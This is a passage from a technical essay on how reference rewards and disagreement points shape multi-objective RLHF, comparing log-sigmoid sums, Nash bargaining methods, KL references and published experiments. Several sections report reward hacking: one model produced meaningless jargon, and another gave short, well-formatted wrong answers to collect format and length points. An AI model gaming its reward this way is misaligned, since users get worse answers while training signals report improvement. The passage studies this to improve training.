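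A reference built from high quantiles may also match no possible completion. The rewards (3, 3) add up to 6, but a, b, c and every lottery over them each have rewards that add up to 2. In *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022) state the usual condition for Nash's solution, which is that at least one available point must give every party strictly more than disagreement. If (3, 3) is the disagreement point, every available outcome gives at least one party less than disagreement does, so the classical problem has no solution.

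The log-sigmoid sum still ranks the three completions. Their sigmoid products are 0.009 for a, 0.014 for b and 0.009 for c. With γ = 1 and a uniform starting policy, training gives b a probability of 44%, compared with 51% when both references are 0.

Such combinations should be common when principles conflict, because the samples that score highest for helpfulness are then rarely the ones that score highest for harmlessness. A developer may want the model to aim for both scores even if it can't reach both, so these references make sense as targets. But they don't make sense as a fallback, because the outcome they describe doesn't exist.

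### Averaging several references

With only one sampled reference, the win probability depends on which completion happened to be sampled, so a developer may prefer to use several. Fu and colleagues compare each new completion with M references and average the M win probabilities. Shen and colleagues average the reference rewards and don't apply a sigmoid. A developer who uses the log-sigmoid could instead average the logarithms of the win probabilities.

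These methods can give very different results. Suppose the two references have rewards of 0 and 6:

| What the developer averages | Win probability at reward 2 | Win probability at reward 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Win probabilities | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Reference rewards | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Logarithms of win probabilities | 0.13 | 0.34 |

A completion with a reward of 2 has win probabilities of 0.88 and 0.02 against the two references. The average of these, 0.45, is its chance of beating a reference drawn at random. Averaging the reference rewards instead gives a single reference of 3, which the completion beats with probability σ(−1), or 0.27. Averaging the logarithms of the two win probabilities gives their geometric mean, which is low unless the completion does well against both references. The geometric mean never exceeds the other two results. Averaging the probabilities gives a higher result than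 averaging the reference rewards when the completion's reward is 2, but a lower one when it is 4.

What the developer averages also affects how much influence a principle has. Raising the reward from 2 to 4 raises the log-sigmoid by exactly 1 if the developer averages reference rewards or logarithms, but by only 0.20 if the developer averages probabilities. The average probability changes little because the completion already beats the weak reference at a reward of 2 and still usually loses to the strong one at a reward of 4.

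Averaging probabilities can therefore weaken a principle on which the reference policy is inconsistent. Shen and colleagues mention that a higher sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, makes the baseline completions more varied. This extra variety affects an averaged reward baseline only if it shifts the mean, but it can also flatten the curve when probabilities are averaged.

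When there are several principles, the developer must also decide whether to average before or after multiplying. Take a and c as the two references:

| Completion | Average first, then multiply | Multiply first, then average |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.192 | 0.134 |
| b | 0.250 | 0.105 |
| c | 0.192 | 0.134 |

Averaging each principle's win probabilities over the references before multiplying them puts b ahead, because b has an even chance of beating a randomly drawn reference under each principle. If the probabilities are multiplied first, b gets full credit only when it beats the same reference under both principles, which it seldom does because a is more helpful and c is more harmless. Completions a and c do better because each ties with itself. A developer who wants compromises should therefore average each principle's win probabilities separately before multiplying.

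### A threshold set by hand

Maura-Rivero and colleagues use no reference completion. They chose the threshold τ of their Inada-inspired transformation, the slope below it and the curvature above it by trying a small grid of values. They kept the combination with the highest average of the helpfulness and harmlessness win rates on validation data, which was a threshold of 0, with a slope of 2 below it and a logarithm above it.

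A fixed threshold lets the reward model's arbitrary constant affect the result. Suppose two completions have harmlessness rewards of 1 and −1. The transformation turns these into 0.69 and −2, a margin of 2.69. If both rewards are 3 higher on another prompt because the constant differs, the margin falls to 0.51. If both are 3 lower, it rises to 4. The helpfulness needed to offset the difference therefore varies almost eightfold.

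Wang and colleagues therefore call a reference that is constant across prompts "fundamentally not meaningful". They are right about what comparison data can determine, but a trained reward model still assigns some constant to each prompt. If those constants vary little, a fixed threshold can still work. The improvement in harmlessness that Maura-Rivero and colleagues report is consistent with this.

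Their experiments provide little evidence about the threshold τ, because they tested each setting by returning it to the value that would leave the reward unchanged, and τ was already at that value, 0. Reducing the slope below the threshold from 2 to 1, however, cut the helpfulness win rate from 52% to 7%, because the model began to evade questions. One couldn't have predicted from the formula alone that a milder penalty for harm would make the model less helpful. They list better methods for choosing τ as a topic for further research.

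Hand-set thresholds are easier to defend when the scale already has a meaning. Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *C-MORAL*, train language models to modify candidate drug molecules so that some properties improve and others stay roughly the same. If a property v should increase, its score is

σ(α(v − T)),

where the target T is the starting molecule's value plus a required improvement Δ, and the steepness α is inversely proportional to Δ. With α = 5/Δ, an unchanged molecule scores 0.007, one that reaches the target scores 0.5, and one that improves by twice the required amount scores 0.99. A property that is already satisfactory gets the product of two sigmoids, which stays high while the value remains within Δ of where it began. The overall reward is the geometric mean of the scores.

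This design also avoids the log-sigmoid sum's sensitivity to the units of each reward. If a chemist halves the unit of measurement, v, T and Δ all double, and the score stays the same. The starting molecule and the required improvement fix the zero and the unit of the scale, whereas a reference completion fixes only the zero. Language-model developers could use the same design if they could say how large an improvement in helpfulness is worth as much as a given improvement in harmlessness.

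### The worst score in the current sample

All the references so far can stay fixed while the model trains, but some methods recompute the reference from the model's latest output. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a ByteDance shopping recommender that generates whole lists of products, videos, livestreams and advertisements. Reward models score each list for clicks, orders, sales value and repeat purchases.

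During training, the system samples a group of lists for the same request. For each objective, it subtracts the group's lowest score from each list's score and divides by the difference between the group's highest and lowest scores. It raises any result below 0.0001 to 0.0001, then takes a weighted geometric mean of each list's results across the objectives.

Apart from the floor, this is a weighted Nash product. The disagreement point is the sampled group's anti-utopia point, which combines the worst score on each objective. Dividing by the range scales all the gains on an objective by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

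The weakness of this baseline is that a useless sample can change which of the good ones wins. Suppose there are two equally weighted objectives and the group contains lists with scores of (10, 4), (6, 6) and (0, 2). The minimum is (0, 2). If the group also contains a list with scores of (0, 0), the minimum becomes (0, 0):

| List | Product of gains over (0, 2) | Product of gains over (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
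| (10, 4) | 10 × 2 = 20 | 10 × 4 = 40 |
| (6, 6) | 6 × 4 = 24 | 6 × 6 = 36 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 0 × 2 = 0 |
| (0, 0) | not in the group | 0 |

The balanced list (6, 6) wins in the smaller group, but (10, 4) wins once (0, 0) is added, even though (0, 0) is no better than any other list under either objective. Nash's independence axiom doesn't prohibit this reversal, because it applies only when the disagreement point stays the same.

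A very bad sample also reduces the influence of the objective on which it scores badly. If the extra list had scores of (0, −20), the products would be 240 for (10, 4) and 156 for (6, 6), so (10, 4) would lead by even more. If the second objective were harmlessness, one extremely harmful completion in the group would make the rule less sensitive to differences in harmlessness among the rest. Larger groups are more likely to contain such a completion.

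Without the floor, a list with the lowest score for any objective would get a reward of zero. With the floor and four equal weights, a list that comes last for clicks but first for everything else would get 0.0001^(1/4), or 0.1. The developers tune the actual weights, so the effect of the floor differs between objectives.

In live tests, the new recommender raised sales value per user by 2.63% compared with its predecessor. Those tests compared complete systems, so they don't show whether the group minimum is a better baseline than a fixed one.

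### The current parameters and the competitive equilibrium

In Nash-MTL, the method that Navon and colleagues introduced, tasks bargain over each small change to the model's parameters, Δθ, with no change as the disagreement point. Each task's utility is

g·Δθ,

where g points in the direction that improves the task fastest. The utility approximates the improvement from the step. If two tasks have g = (10, 0) and g = (0, 1), simply adding the vectors gives (10, 1), so the first coordinate dominates. Nash's rule gives each task a weight inversely proportional to the length of its vector when the vectors are at right angles. The resulting direction is (1, 1).

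Navon and colleagues consider scale invariance the only one of Nash's axioms that isn't natural in this setting, but they argue that it is useful because it stops tasks with large gradients from dominating. They also assume that the task gradients are linearly independent until training reaches a point where no small step can help every task. This assumption guarantees that some step improves on the disagreement point, whereas using separate quantiles does not.

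Because the baseline moves with the parameters, each step protects what the model has already achieved. If a model starts out very helpful but not very harmless, an exact version of the method would never accept a step that gives up a little helpfulness for a large gain in harmlessness. The starting model therefore influences the final balance, even though the method treats the tasks equally at every step.

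The protection is less secure in practice. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* used Nash-MTL and other methods to train small language models on mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Nash-MTL improved all three on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, but on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base it improved conciseness and clarity and reduced accuracy. Nash-MTL bargains at each step over the estimated gains from a small change, so noisy estimates and larger changes can still leave an objective worse off.

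*Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* uses a competitive equilibrium as its disagreement point. To find it, the method divides the parameters into blocks, gives each block its own loss to minimise, and trains the blocks against one another until the gradient of each loss with respect to its own block is close to zero. The cooperative phase then maximises the product of the improvements, δ − f, where f is the current value of a loss and δ is its value at the equilibrium.

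The logarithm of an improvement is undefined when a loss rises above its disagreement level. The method therefore replaces each improvement g with a smooth positive function, softplus:

(1/κ) log(1 + e^(κg)).

With κ = 5, as in the experiments, an improvement of 1 becomes 1.001, no improvement becomes 0.14, and a deterioration of 1 becomes 0.001. The marginal weight approaches 5 as the deterioration grows, until a small constant added for numerical stability begins to dominate. As with the capped weights in other methods, improvements in other objectives can still outweigh a deterioration in one.

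This baseline favours an objective that does well when each block of parameters is trained to minimise its own loss, so the result depends on how the designer divides the parameters. In the main experiment, the division follows from the problem because three small networks each cover one region of a simulated fluid flow. A language model has no separate blocks for helpfulness and harmlessness, so a developer would have to invent them, and a different division could produce a different disagreement point.

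### The two roles of the reference policy

A developer can sample reference completions from the reference policy, which determines the reference rewards. The reference policy also supplies the probabilities π0 in the KL penalty. According to Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the model in the KL penalty is usually the instruction-tuned model, but can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning.

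The solution to the KL-penalised objective separates the two roles. For completions y and y',

log[π*(y)/π*(y')] = log[π0(y)/π0(y')] + [u(y) − u(y')]/γ.

Reference rewards enter through the utility u. The penalty enters through π0, and it pulls the policy towards existing behaviour whatever the rewards are. With two principles, the best policy gives each completion a probability proportional to

[p1 × p2 × π0(y)^γ]^(1/γ),

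so the model's existing habits enter the product much as an additional principle would, with a weight of γ.

Suppose the starting model π0 produces completion a 90% of the time, and completions b and c 5% each. With reference rewards of (0, 0), b has the highest log-sigmoid sum. But with γ = 1, training lowers a's probability only to 85% and raises b's to 10%. Changing the reference rewards could offset the advantage that a gets from π0, but wouldn't remove it.

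The reward baseline and the reference policy in the KL penalty can come from different sources. A developer might score completions against a stock refusal while the KL penalty keeps the policy close to a model that seldom refuses. *OneTrans-GSR* takes its reward baseline from the current group but uses a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning in the KL penalty.

The KL penalty can also use several reference models. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that a weighted sum of ordinary KL penalties is equivalent to a single penalty whose reference is the models' normalised geometric mean. If the penalties use the reverse order, KL(π0 ‖ π), the single reference is the weighted arithmetic mean.

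The difference resembles the one between averaging logarithms and averaging probabilities. Suppose one model produces completion a 80% of the time and b 20%, while another produces c 80% of the time and b 20%. With equal weights, the geometric mean gives b a probability of 100%, because b is the only completion that both models can produce. The arithmetic mean gives a and c 40% each and b 20%. Real language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but the geometric mean still penalizes completions that are very unlikely under one of the models. The choice of KL reference can therefore favor a compromise before any reward model scores it.

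*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) notes that successful methods for training reasoning models, such as DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, omit the KL penalty against the reference policy. Without this penalty, the reference policy can affect the objective only through the reference rewards.

### Replacing the reference policy with a newer checkpoint

Other developers keep the KL penalty but periodically replace π0 with a recent copy of the model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) explains that the penalty can dominate the training signal as the policy moves away from its reference, so updates shrink. Resetting the reference lets the policy keep improving while the penalty still limits sudden changes. The method also restarts the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter updates.

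If the utility stays the same and each phase of training reaches its optimum, a reset repeats the same adjustment. The policy after one phase is proportional to π0 exp(u/γ). Using it as the new reference gives a policy proportional to π0 exp(2u/γ), and after i phases the result is

π0 exp(iu/γ).

This is the policy that a single phase would produce with the original reference and a penalty of γ/i. In the example with starting probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, and reward references fixed at (0, 0), the probabilities change as follows:

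| Phases completed | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| 4 | 47% | 50% | 3% |
| 10 | 1% | 99% | less than 1% |

The pull towards the original behaviour gradually disappears, and the log-sigmoid sum determines the result.

Actual training seldom reaches the optimum, so a reset and a weaker penalty aren't interchangeable. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with a schedule that used γ/i in phase i but kept the original reference. The schedule did better than a constant penalty but worse than resets. According to the paper, a reset, unlike a weaker penalty towards the original model, keeps the policy close to the region found in the previous phase, where the reward model is still accurate.

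The calculation changes if the developer also takes new reference rewards from each checkpoint, such as the current policy's average rewards. For the policy that produces completion a 90% of the time, these averages are 2.7 for helpfulness and −0.7 for harmlessness. The difference is 3.4, so a now ranks first. Training raises its probability to 97%, which moves the averages closer to a's own rewards, and a second phase raises it to 99%. The resets therefore make the full answer more likely, whereas they led to the compromise when the reference rewards were fixed.

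This happens because a, b and c have the same total reward, and the log-sigmoid sum then favours the completion closest to the reference. If some completions were better under both principles, the policy could still move towards them, but the references would rise with it. Suppose a model's typical reward under one principle improves from 0 to 3. With the reference still at 0, the marginal weight of further improvement is 0.05. If a new checkpoint moves the reference to 3, the weight returns to 0.5. The sigmoid then no longer limits the total benefit from raising a reward over several phases, and errors in the reward model at high rewards regain their influence on training.

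## What training experiments show about reference choice

Most experiments with transformed rewards test whether the transformation beats training on raw rewards. Researchers usually fix the reference reward in advance, and few have varied it. In the original log-sigmoid experiments, Wang and colleagues used different references for different tasks.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness separately

The experiments used two Anthropic datasets, one for helpfulness (about 44,000 items) and one for harmlessness (about 42,000). Each item contains the start of a conversation, two possible final replies and a label showing which reply an annotator preferred. Wang and colleagues trained the reward models on half of each dataset and the policy on the other half. Each reward model was a fine-tuned copy of T5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters. The policy was PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model,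 which they first fine-tuned on the preferred replies in the helpfulness data.

The first experiments covered one principle at a time. For harmlessness, the reference was a variation on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was the 85th percentile of the fine-tuned model's rewards, estimated from 64 completions per prompt. Training policies under several strengths of the KL penalty made it possible to compare the raw and transformed rewards at similar distances from the starting model.

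Two judges scored the results. One was T5-XXL, a larger reward model that was trained on the same preference data but not used to train the policy. The other was a mid-sized PaLM-2 model, which compared pairs of replies. Under both judges and at every KL divergence, the log-sigmoid gave higher win rates than the raw reward. Policies trained with the log-sigmoid also produced fewer completions with very low or very high rewards. They were less likely to format answers as lists or tell people to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer, both of which raw rewards had encouraged.

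An ablation on helpfulness alone tested the two parts of the transformation separately. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as the theory predicts. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference, which in effect sets the reference to 0 on every prompt, did worse than the raw reward. Whether the log-sigmoid helped or hurt therefore depended on the reference.

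The ablation doesn't show why 0 was a bad choice. 0 may have been too high or too low overall, or the problem may have been the reward model's arbitrary constant for each prompt. A run with one constant reference, set to the average of the 85th percentiles, would have distinguished between these explanations.

### Both principles together

Wang and colleagues then combined the two rewards, first in best-of-k sampling with k up to 191 and then in reinforcement learning. The alternative was a weighted sum of raw rewards,

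w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × harmlessness.

They tried nine values of w, from 0.1 to 0.9, and reported the best. A completion counted as a win only if T5-XXL scored it above the starting model's median for both principles. If the two rewards were independent, a quarter of the starting model's own completions would pass this test, but fewer would pass in practice because the rewards conflicted.

The log-sigmoid sum won more often than the weighted sum in both settings. In reinforcement learning, it led even when the policy had moved little from its starting point and had little chance to exploit errors in the reward models. Wang and colleagues attribute this early lead to the log-sigmoid sum's emphasis on satisfying both principles. At larger KL divergences, the weighted sum's win rate fell and the gap grew much wider.

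This measure suits the log-sigmoid sum, since the method and the test both reward completions that do reasonably well under each principle. But it hides how the gains were divided, because a completion that narrowly beats both medians counts the same as one that beats both and has a huge lead in helpfulness. Plots of the separate rewards show that a completion's two rewards were often similar under the log-sigmoid sum, whereas under the weighted sum one was often much higher than the other. The weighted sum even produced some very high harmlessness rewards, although harmlessness had the smaller weight, so the weights were a poor guide to which principle gained.

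### Using a reference in place of a weight

For best-of-k sampling, the best weighted sum gave helpfulness and harmlessness equal weight, so Wang and colleagues set both references to the starting model's median. For reinforcement learning, the best weight for helpfulness was 0.6, so instead of using a weight, they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile and, it seems, left the harmlessness reference at the median.

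A rough calculation, not in their paper, shows how well this substitution works. Consider a completion with the starting model's median reward under both principles. With both references at the median, each principle has a marginal weight of 0.5. The 75th percentile is about 0.7 standard deviations above the median, so raising the helpfulness reference to that level changes its marginal weight to σ(0.7s), where s is the standard deviation of the helpfulness rewards. If s is 1.57, the weight is 0.75, and helpfulness has

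0.75/(0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6

of the total, exactly as in the weighted sum. If s is 1, its share is 0.57.

The match doesn't last, because the marginal weights change during training. If both rewards rise by 2 units and s is 1.57, helpfulness's share of the total weight grows from 0.60 to 0.71. A higher reference also can't reproduce every weight. For a completion at the harmlessness median, even an infinitely high helpfulness reference would give helpfulness only two thirds of the total, whereas a weighted sum can give it any share.

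Wang and colleagues used the reference as a weight, but they didn't measure the effect of the higher reference. That would have required a second set of reinforcement-learning runs with both references at the median. They acknowledge that their settings are "likely not optimal". Other choices also affected the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. For instance, they took the reinforcement-learning prompts only from the helpfulness data, because earlier researchers had needed a larger share of such prompts to manage the conflict between the two principles.

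### Training on the win probability

Fu and colleagues' method, Preference as Reward, trains on the win probability itself. They compared it with eight alternatives, including the raw reward and the log-sigmoid, by training Gemma2-2B for one epoch on about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a dataset of compared completions. They trained with PPO, which uses a second network, called a critic, to predict future reward.

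They tested the resulting models on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge, here DeepSeek-V3, prefers a model's answer to the starting model's, adjusting for answer length. MT-Bench gives answers in two-turn conversations a score out of 10.

| Reward used in training | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw reward | 0.1% | 1.93 |
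| Log-sigmoid, 85th percentile as reference | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Reward rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Win probability, ten references | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Training on the raw reward led to severe reward hacking, in which the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse. When asked for help with a presentation on chip design, one model replied with a string of impressive-sounding but meaningless phrases.

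The log-sigmoid's low win rate of 47.6% is partly due to the adjustment for length. Its answers were over 70% longer than the starting model's, and its win rate without the adjustment was 53.8%.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the logarithm, because the two methods used different references. The log-sigmoid used the 85th percentile of the starting model's rewards, while Preference as Reward averaged the win probabilities against ten of that model's completions. If rewards on a prompt have a standard deviation of 1, an average completion starts about one unit below the 85th percentile. At that point the log-sigmoid has a slope of about 0.74, while the win probability's slope is never more than 0.25. Fu and colleagues list a single KL coefficient for these runs, 0.005, so the log-sigmoid initially rewarded improvement about three times as strongly relative to the penalty.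 Wang and colleagues had adjusted the penalty for each method and compared policies at similar KL divergences.

Fu and colleagues also varied the number of references from one to ten. The reward and the win rate followed similar paths in every case, so a single sampled reference was enough. A sigmoid with no reference did much worse, which agrees with the log-sigmoid ablation. Averaging over references could matter more where the starting model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses.

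They also found that, early in training, the win probability predicted by the reward model tracked the win rate measured by the outside judge, but the agreement weakened above a predicted probability of about 0.8. That probability corresponds to a centred reward of about 1.4, so a reference far below the policy's usual level would put most completions in the range where the reward model is least reliable.

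### A weaker effect under GRPO

Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison between win probability and raw reward with four base models and several training algorithms, using Anthropic's helpfulness data. Under PPO, the raw reward eventually caused training to collapse on Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, while the win probability kept it stable. The benefit was smaller under GRPO. On Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 during training with the raw reward, and ended near 0.62 with the win probability. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the final win rate was slightly higher with the raw reward (0.84) than with the win probability (0.81).

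Their explanation is that GRPO has no critic for large rewards to destabilise. GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation may also contribute. Suppose a group of three has rewards of 0, 1 and 2, which GRPO converts to −1.22, 0 and 1.22. With a reference reward of 1, the win probabilities are 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73, which GRPO converts to the same three numbers, so the sigmoid has no effect. With a reference reward of −2, the win probabilities are 0.88, 0.95 and 0.98, but GRPO stretches them to −1.36, 0.33 and 1.02.

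With several principles, very low references weaken training, and the same division would largely cancel this. The references would still affect the ranking, because dividing every score in a group by the same number doesn't change the order.

All of these runs optimised a single reward, so they can't show how a reference divides gains between principles. They do provide evidence that a reference near the policy's current level makes training more stable. Even for one reward, Fu and colleagues report that the method does little to improve the best checkpoint's win rate. Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, which gives a developer more time to stop training.

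### Moving one reward's threshold

The closest existing test of allocation is in an appendix by Maura-Rivero and colleagues, which reports results for the other thresholds τ they tried. In one set of runs, as in their main experiment, they transformed only the harmlessness reward and compared each trained model with one trained on the sum of the raw rewards.

The table gives the average preference for the new model, with ties counting as half a win, so 0.50 means the two models did equally well. The first number in each cell is for harmlessness and the second for helpfulness.

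| Transformation of the harmlessness reward | τ = −10 | τ = −1 | τ = 0 | τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shift only | 0.55, 0.51 | 0.49, 0.63 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.55, 0.52 |
| Slope 2 below τ, logarithm above | 0.57, 0.55 | 0.50, 0.62 | 0.61, 0.52 | 0.54, 0.17 |
| Slope 3 below τ, logarithm above | 0.47, 0.49 | 0.54, 0.58 | 0.55, 0.60 | 0.37, 0.57 |

In the second and third rows, raising τ makes the transformed reward at least as steep at every level of harmlessness, so harmlessness should increase, probably at the expense of helpfulness. The results don't show this pattern. With a slope of 2, the preference for harmlessness goes down, up and down again. Helpfulness drops to 0.17 at τ = 5, as predicted, but with the steeper slope of 3 it is 0.57 at the same threshold, and harmlessness falls to 0.37.

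The first row helps explain why. Its transformation only adds a constant to the reward, which can't change the optimal policy, yet the preference for helpfulness varies from 0.50 to 0.63. The published standard errors, about 0.01, are roughly what the number of test prompts alone would produce. The rest of the variation presumably comes from training, and is large enough to account for many of the differences in the other rows.

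Maura-Rivero and colleagues ran a similar search that transformed only the helpfulness reward. With a slope of 2 and a logarithm above the threshold τ, helpfulness preferences were 0.49, 0.24 and 0.56 for τ = −5, −3 and 0. The highest threshold did best for helpfulness, as expected, but the middle one did far worse than the lowest.

Even a clear pattern would have been only indirect evidence about reference completions, because the objective added one transformed reward to one raw reward and the threshold was the same for every prompt.

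### Recent work on combining rewards

Some newer experiments examine the rule for combining rewards. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that can occur even when every reward measures something useful. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems with equally weighted rewards for a correct answer, the required format and an acceptable length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to give short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earn two of the three points.

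Multiplying the three rewards would give such an answer 0 instead of 2. But it would also give 0 to every other wrong answer, so the policy would get no credit for better formatting until it solved the problem. A log-sigmoid sum would still give some credit for formatting, and how much would depend on the references.

Yuan and colleagues used a weighted sum of rewards and adjusted the weights during training. They multiplied three signals to get each reward's weight: how far its average was below the average across all the rewards, how much it varied, and whether it had stopped improving. Compared with fixed equal weights, this raised average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 37.5% to 60.7% but lowered the format score from 94.4% to 70.2%.

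The first signal uses the average of all the rewards as a moving baseline. Suppose the averages are 0.3 for accuracy and 0.9 for both format and length. The accuracy signal is then about seven times as large as each of the others. Adding 0.6 to every accuracy reward would make the three signals equal without changing any answer. The method avoids this problem by assuming that all the rewards have comparable scales from 0 to 1, which isn't true of reward models trained on comparisons.

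*SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies several measures of a model's reasoning quality. The reward is 0 if the final answer is wrong. Otherwise, it is the share of reasoning steps that are useful, multiplied by penalties for mechanical, redundant, abandoned or mistaken steps, and by a mild penalty for the number of steps. The paper keeps every penalty factor above 0 so that no single kind of bad step can reduce the whole reward to 0.

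On one training set, this stage raised the share of useful steps from 60.7% to 64.5% and cut the average length by 16%, while accuracy rose only from 65.9% to 66.4%. An earlier stage with a different reward had produced nearly all the accuracy gain. The zeros in this product have a clear meaning, so the method needs no reference completion.

Gao and colleagues argue on geometric grounds for multiplying rewards, because a sum drives a model towards extreme solutions that maximise an easy property of a molecule and sacrifice another. The argument holds when the Pareto frontier bends inwards, so that compromises lie below the straight line between the extremes. When the frontier bulges outwards, a sum can select a compromise too.

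The shopping recommender in *OneTrans-GSR*, which multiplies gains over the worst list in each group, offers a direct comparison with other ways of combining rewards. The numbers are relative gains in reward-model scores over the lists that the previous system had shown:

| Training method | Clicks | Orders | Sales value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted geometric mean | 0.077 | 0.313 | 0.287 |
| GRPO | 0.075 | 0.261 | 0.206 |
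| GDPO | 0.149 | 0.252 | 0.105 |

GDPO, which adds separately normalised rewards, nearly doubled the gain in clicks but achieved much less in sales value. The aggregation method thus affected which objective gained. Some of the gaps are uncertain because the gains in sales value varied from day to day by 0.06 for the geometric mean and 0.105 for GDPO. The comparison also changes the whole aggregation method, so it doesn't show whether the group minimum caused any of the difference.

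### The missing experiment

None of these studies changes one principle's reference in a log-sigmoid sum, holds the others fixed, and measures which principles gain. A researcher could first test this without training by drawing 191 completions per prompt, scoring each once for helpfulness and harmlessness, and then picking the best one under each of many pairs of references.

Raising the helpfulness reference cannot lower the selected completion's helpfulness reward. Experiments still need to measure how much that reward rises, how much harmlessness falls, and whether outside judges agree.

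For reinforcement learning, the researcher could set each reference to the 10th, 50th or 90th percentile of the starting model's rewards, which gives nine combinations. Changing one percentile at a time would show the effect of each reference. Changing both together would test the prediction that high common references make the rule more tolerant of lopsided completions. Running each combination with three random seeds would take 27 runs, before any adjustment of the KL penalty. Maura-Rivero and colleagues tried 42 settings in their two searches.

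Several features of the earlier experiments suggest how to run this one:

- Compare policies at equal KL divergence, since low references otherwise weaken training.
- Report helpfulness and harmlessness separately, using judges that played no part in training and the same comparison completions throughout.
- Include runs that only add a constant to a raw reward. Any difference between them measures the noise in training.
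- Separate ordinary prompts from borderline ones such as the pyrotechnics request, because the two principles seldom conflict over a cooking question.

The researcher should also train on weighted sums of raw rewards, with weights chosen to match the marginal weights at the starting model's median completion. If both methods divide the gains in the same way throughout training, the reference only sets the weights indirectly. If they divide the gains increasingly differently as rewards rise, the reference has an effect beyond setting the weights.

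According to a result in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, a small training step changes a principle's average reward in proportion to the covariance between that principle's reward and the combined score, measured over the policy's own completions. This would give a prediction for each run. If completions a, b and c from the earlier example start with equal probabilities and both references are 0, each principle's reward has zero covariance with the log-sigmoid sum, so neither average should rise at first. Raising A's reference to 3 changes the covariances to 1.37 for A and −1.37 for B, so A's average reward should at first rise as much as B's falls.

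A developer could calculate the covariances before training, since they require only scored samples. But they predict only the first steps of training, and the starting model also matters. In the same paper, Nash-MTL and most of the other methods lost accuracy on one small Qwen model but improved all three objectives on another. The experiment would therefore need more than one starting model before its results could guide a developer's choice of reference.

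## Whether any baseline can be justified as non-arbitrary

Even a complete set of such experiments would show only what effect each reference has. A developer who has to defend one reference against another also needs a reason for choosing it. The reason might be that the baseline is what would really happen if the parties didn't agree, that it follows from the available options or from a view about what each party is owed, or that the parties chose it themselves.

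### What happens without agreement

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, connect Nash's formula to two models in which the parties take turns making offers. In one model, the parties want to settle because they are impatient, and in the other because the talks may break down. Each model has a single equilibrium, and its outcome approaches the Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible, provided that the analyst uses the proper disagreement point and utilities that reflect the reason for settling.

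A simple case shows where the disagreement point comes from. Suppose two parties are dividing 100 euros and care only about expected money. Each rejected offer ends the talks with probability ε, and the parties then receive d1 and d2. Let x be the first party's share when it makes the offer, and y its share when the other party does. Each offer gives the other side just enough to accept, so

100 − x = (1 − ε)(100 − y) + εd2,

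y = (1 − ε)x + εd1.

Solving for x gives

x = [100 + (1 − ε)d1 − d2]/(2 − ε).

If a breakdown would leave the first party with 20 euros and the second with nothing, and ε is 0.1, then x is 62.1 and y is 57.9. As ε approaches 0, both approach 60, which is the first party's share under Nash's rule. The disagreement point here is the outcome of a breakdown, whereas in the model with impatient parties it is what they receive while the talks continue.

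A job offer or a rival buyer is different, because a party gets it only by leaving the talks. *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) criticises economists for treating such outside options as disagreement payoffs. Its strategic analysis predicts that an outside option doesn't affect the deal unless a party would otherwise leave to take it. If two parties are splitting 100 euros and get nothing during the talks, an outside option of 20 euros for one of them leaves the split at 50–50, since that party already gets more than 20. An outside option of 70 euros raises its share to exactly 70. Using these amounts as disagreement payoffs, as is conventional, would instead give it 60 and 85 euros. In the experiment, the strategic prediction performed well against the conventional one.

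Even when a fallback is real, its effect depends on how the negotiation works. With completions a, b and c and a disagreement point of (0, 0), the classical solution gives principle A an expected reward of 1. A fallback worth 0.5 would raise that to 1.25 if treated as A's disagreement payoff, but would leave it at 1 if treated as an outside option. Principles don't exchange offers, grow impatient or walk out, so nothing about them determines which treatment is right.

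*Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome* (Vartiainen, 2007) describes two roommates who share the only available apartment in town and are negotiating over cleaning, music and guests. If they fail to agree, they still have to live together, but the description of the problem doesn't specify how. Helpfulness and harmlessness are in a similar position, since the model will give the user some response whether or not anyone has found a compromise between them.

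A developer could make refusal a real fallback by programming the system to send one whenever no completion scores well enough under every principle. But the developer could equally have chosen a short general answer, so the fallback would need its own justification.

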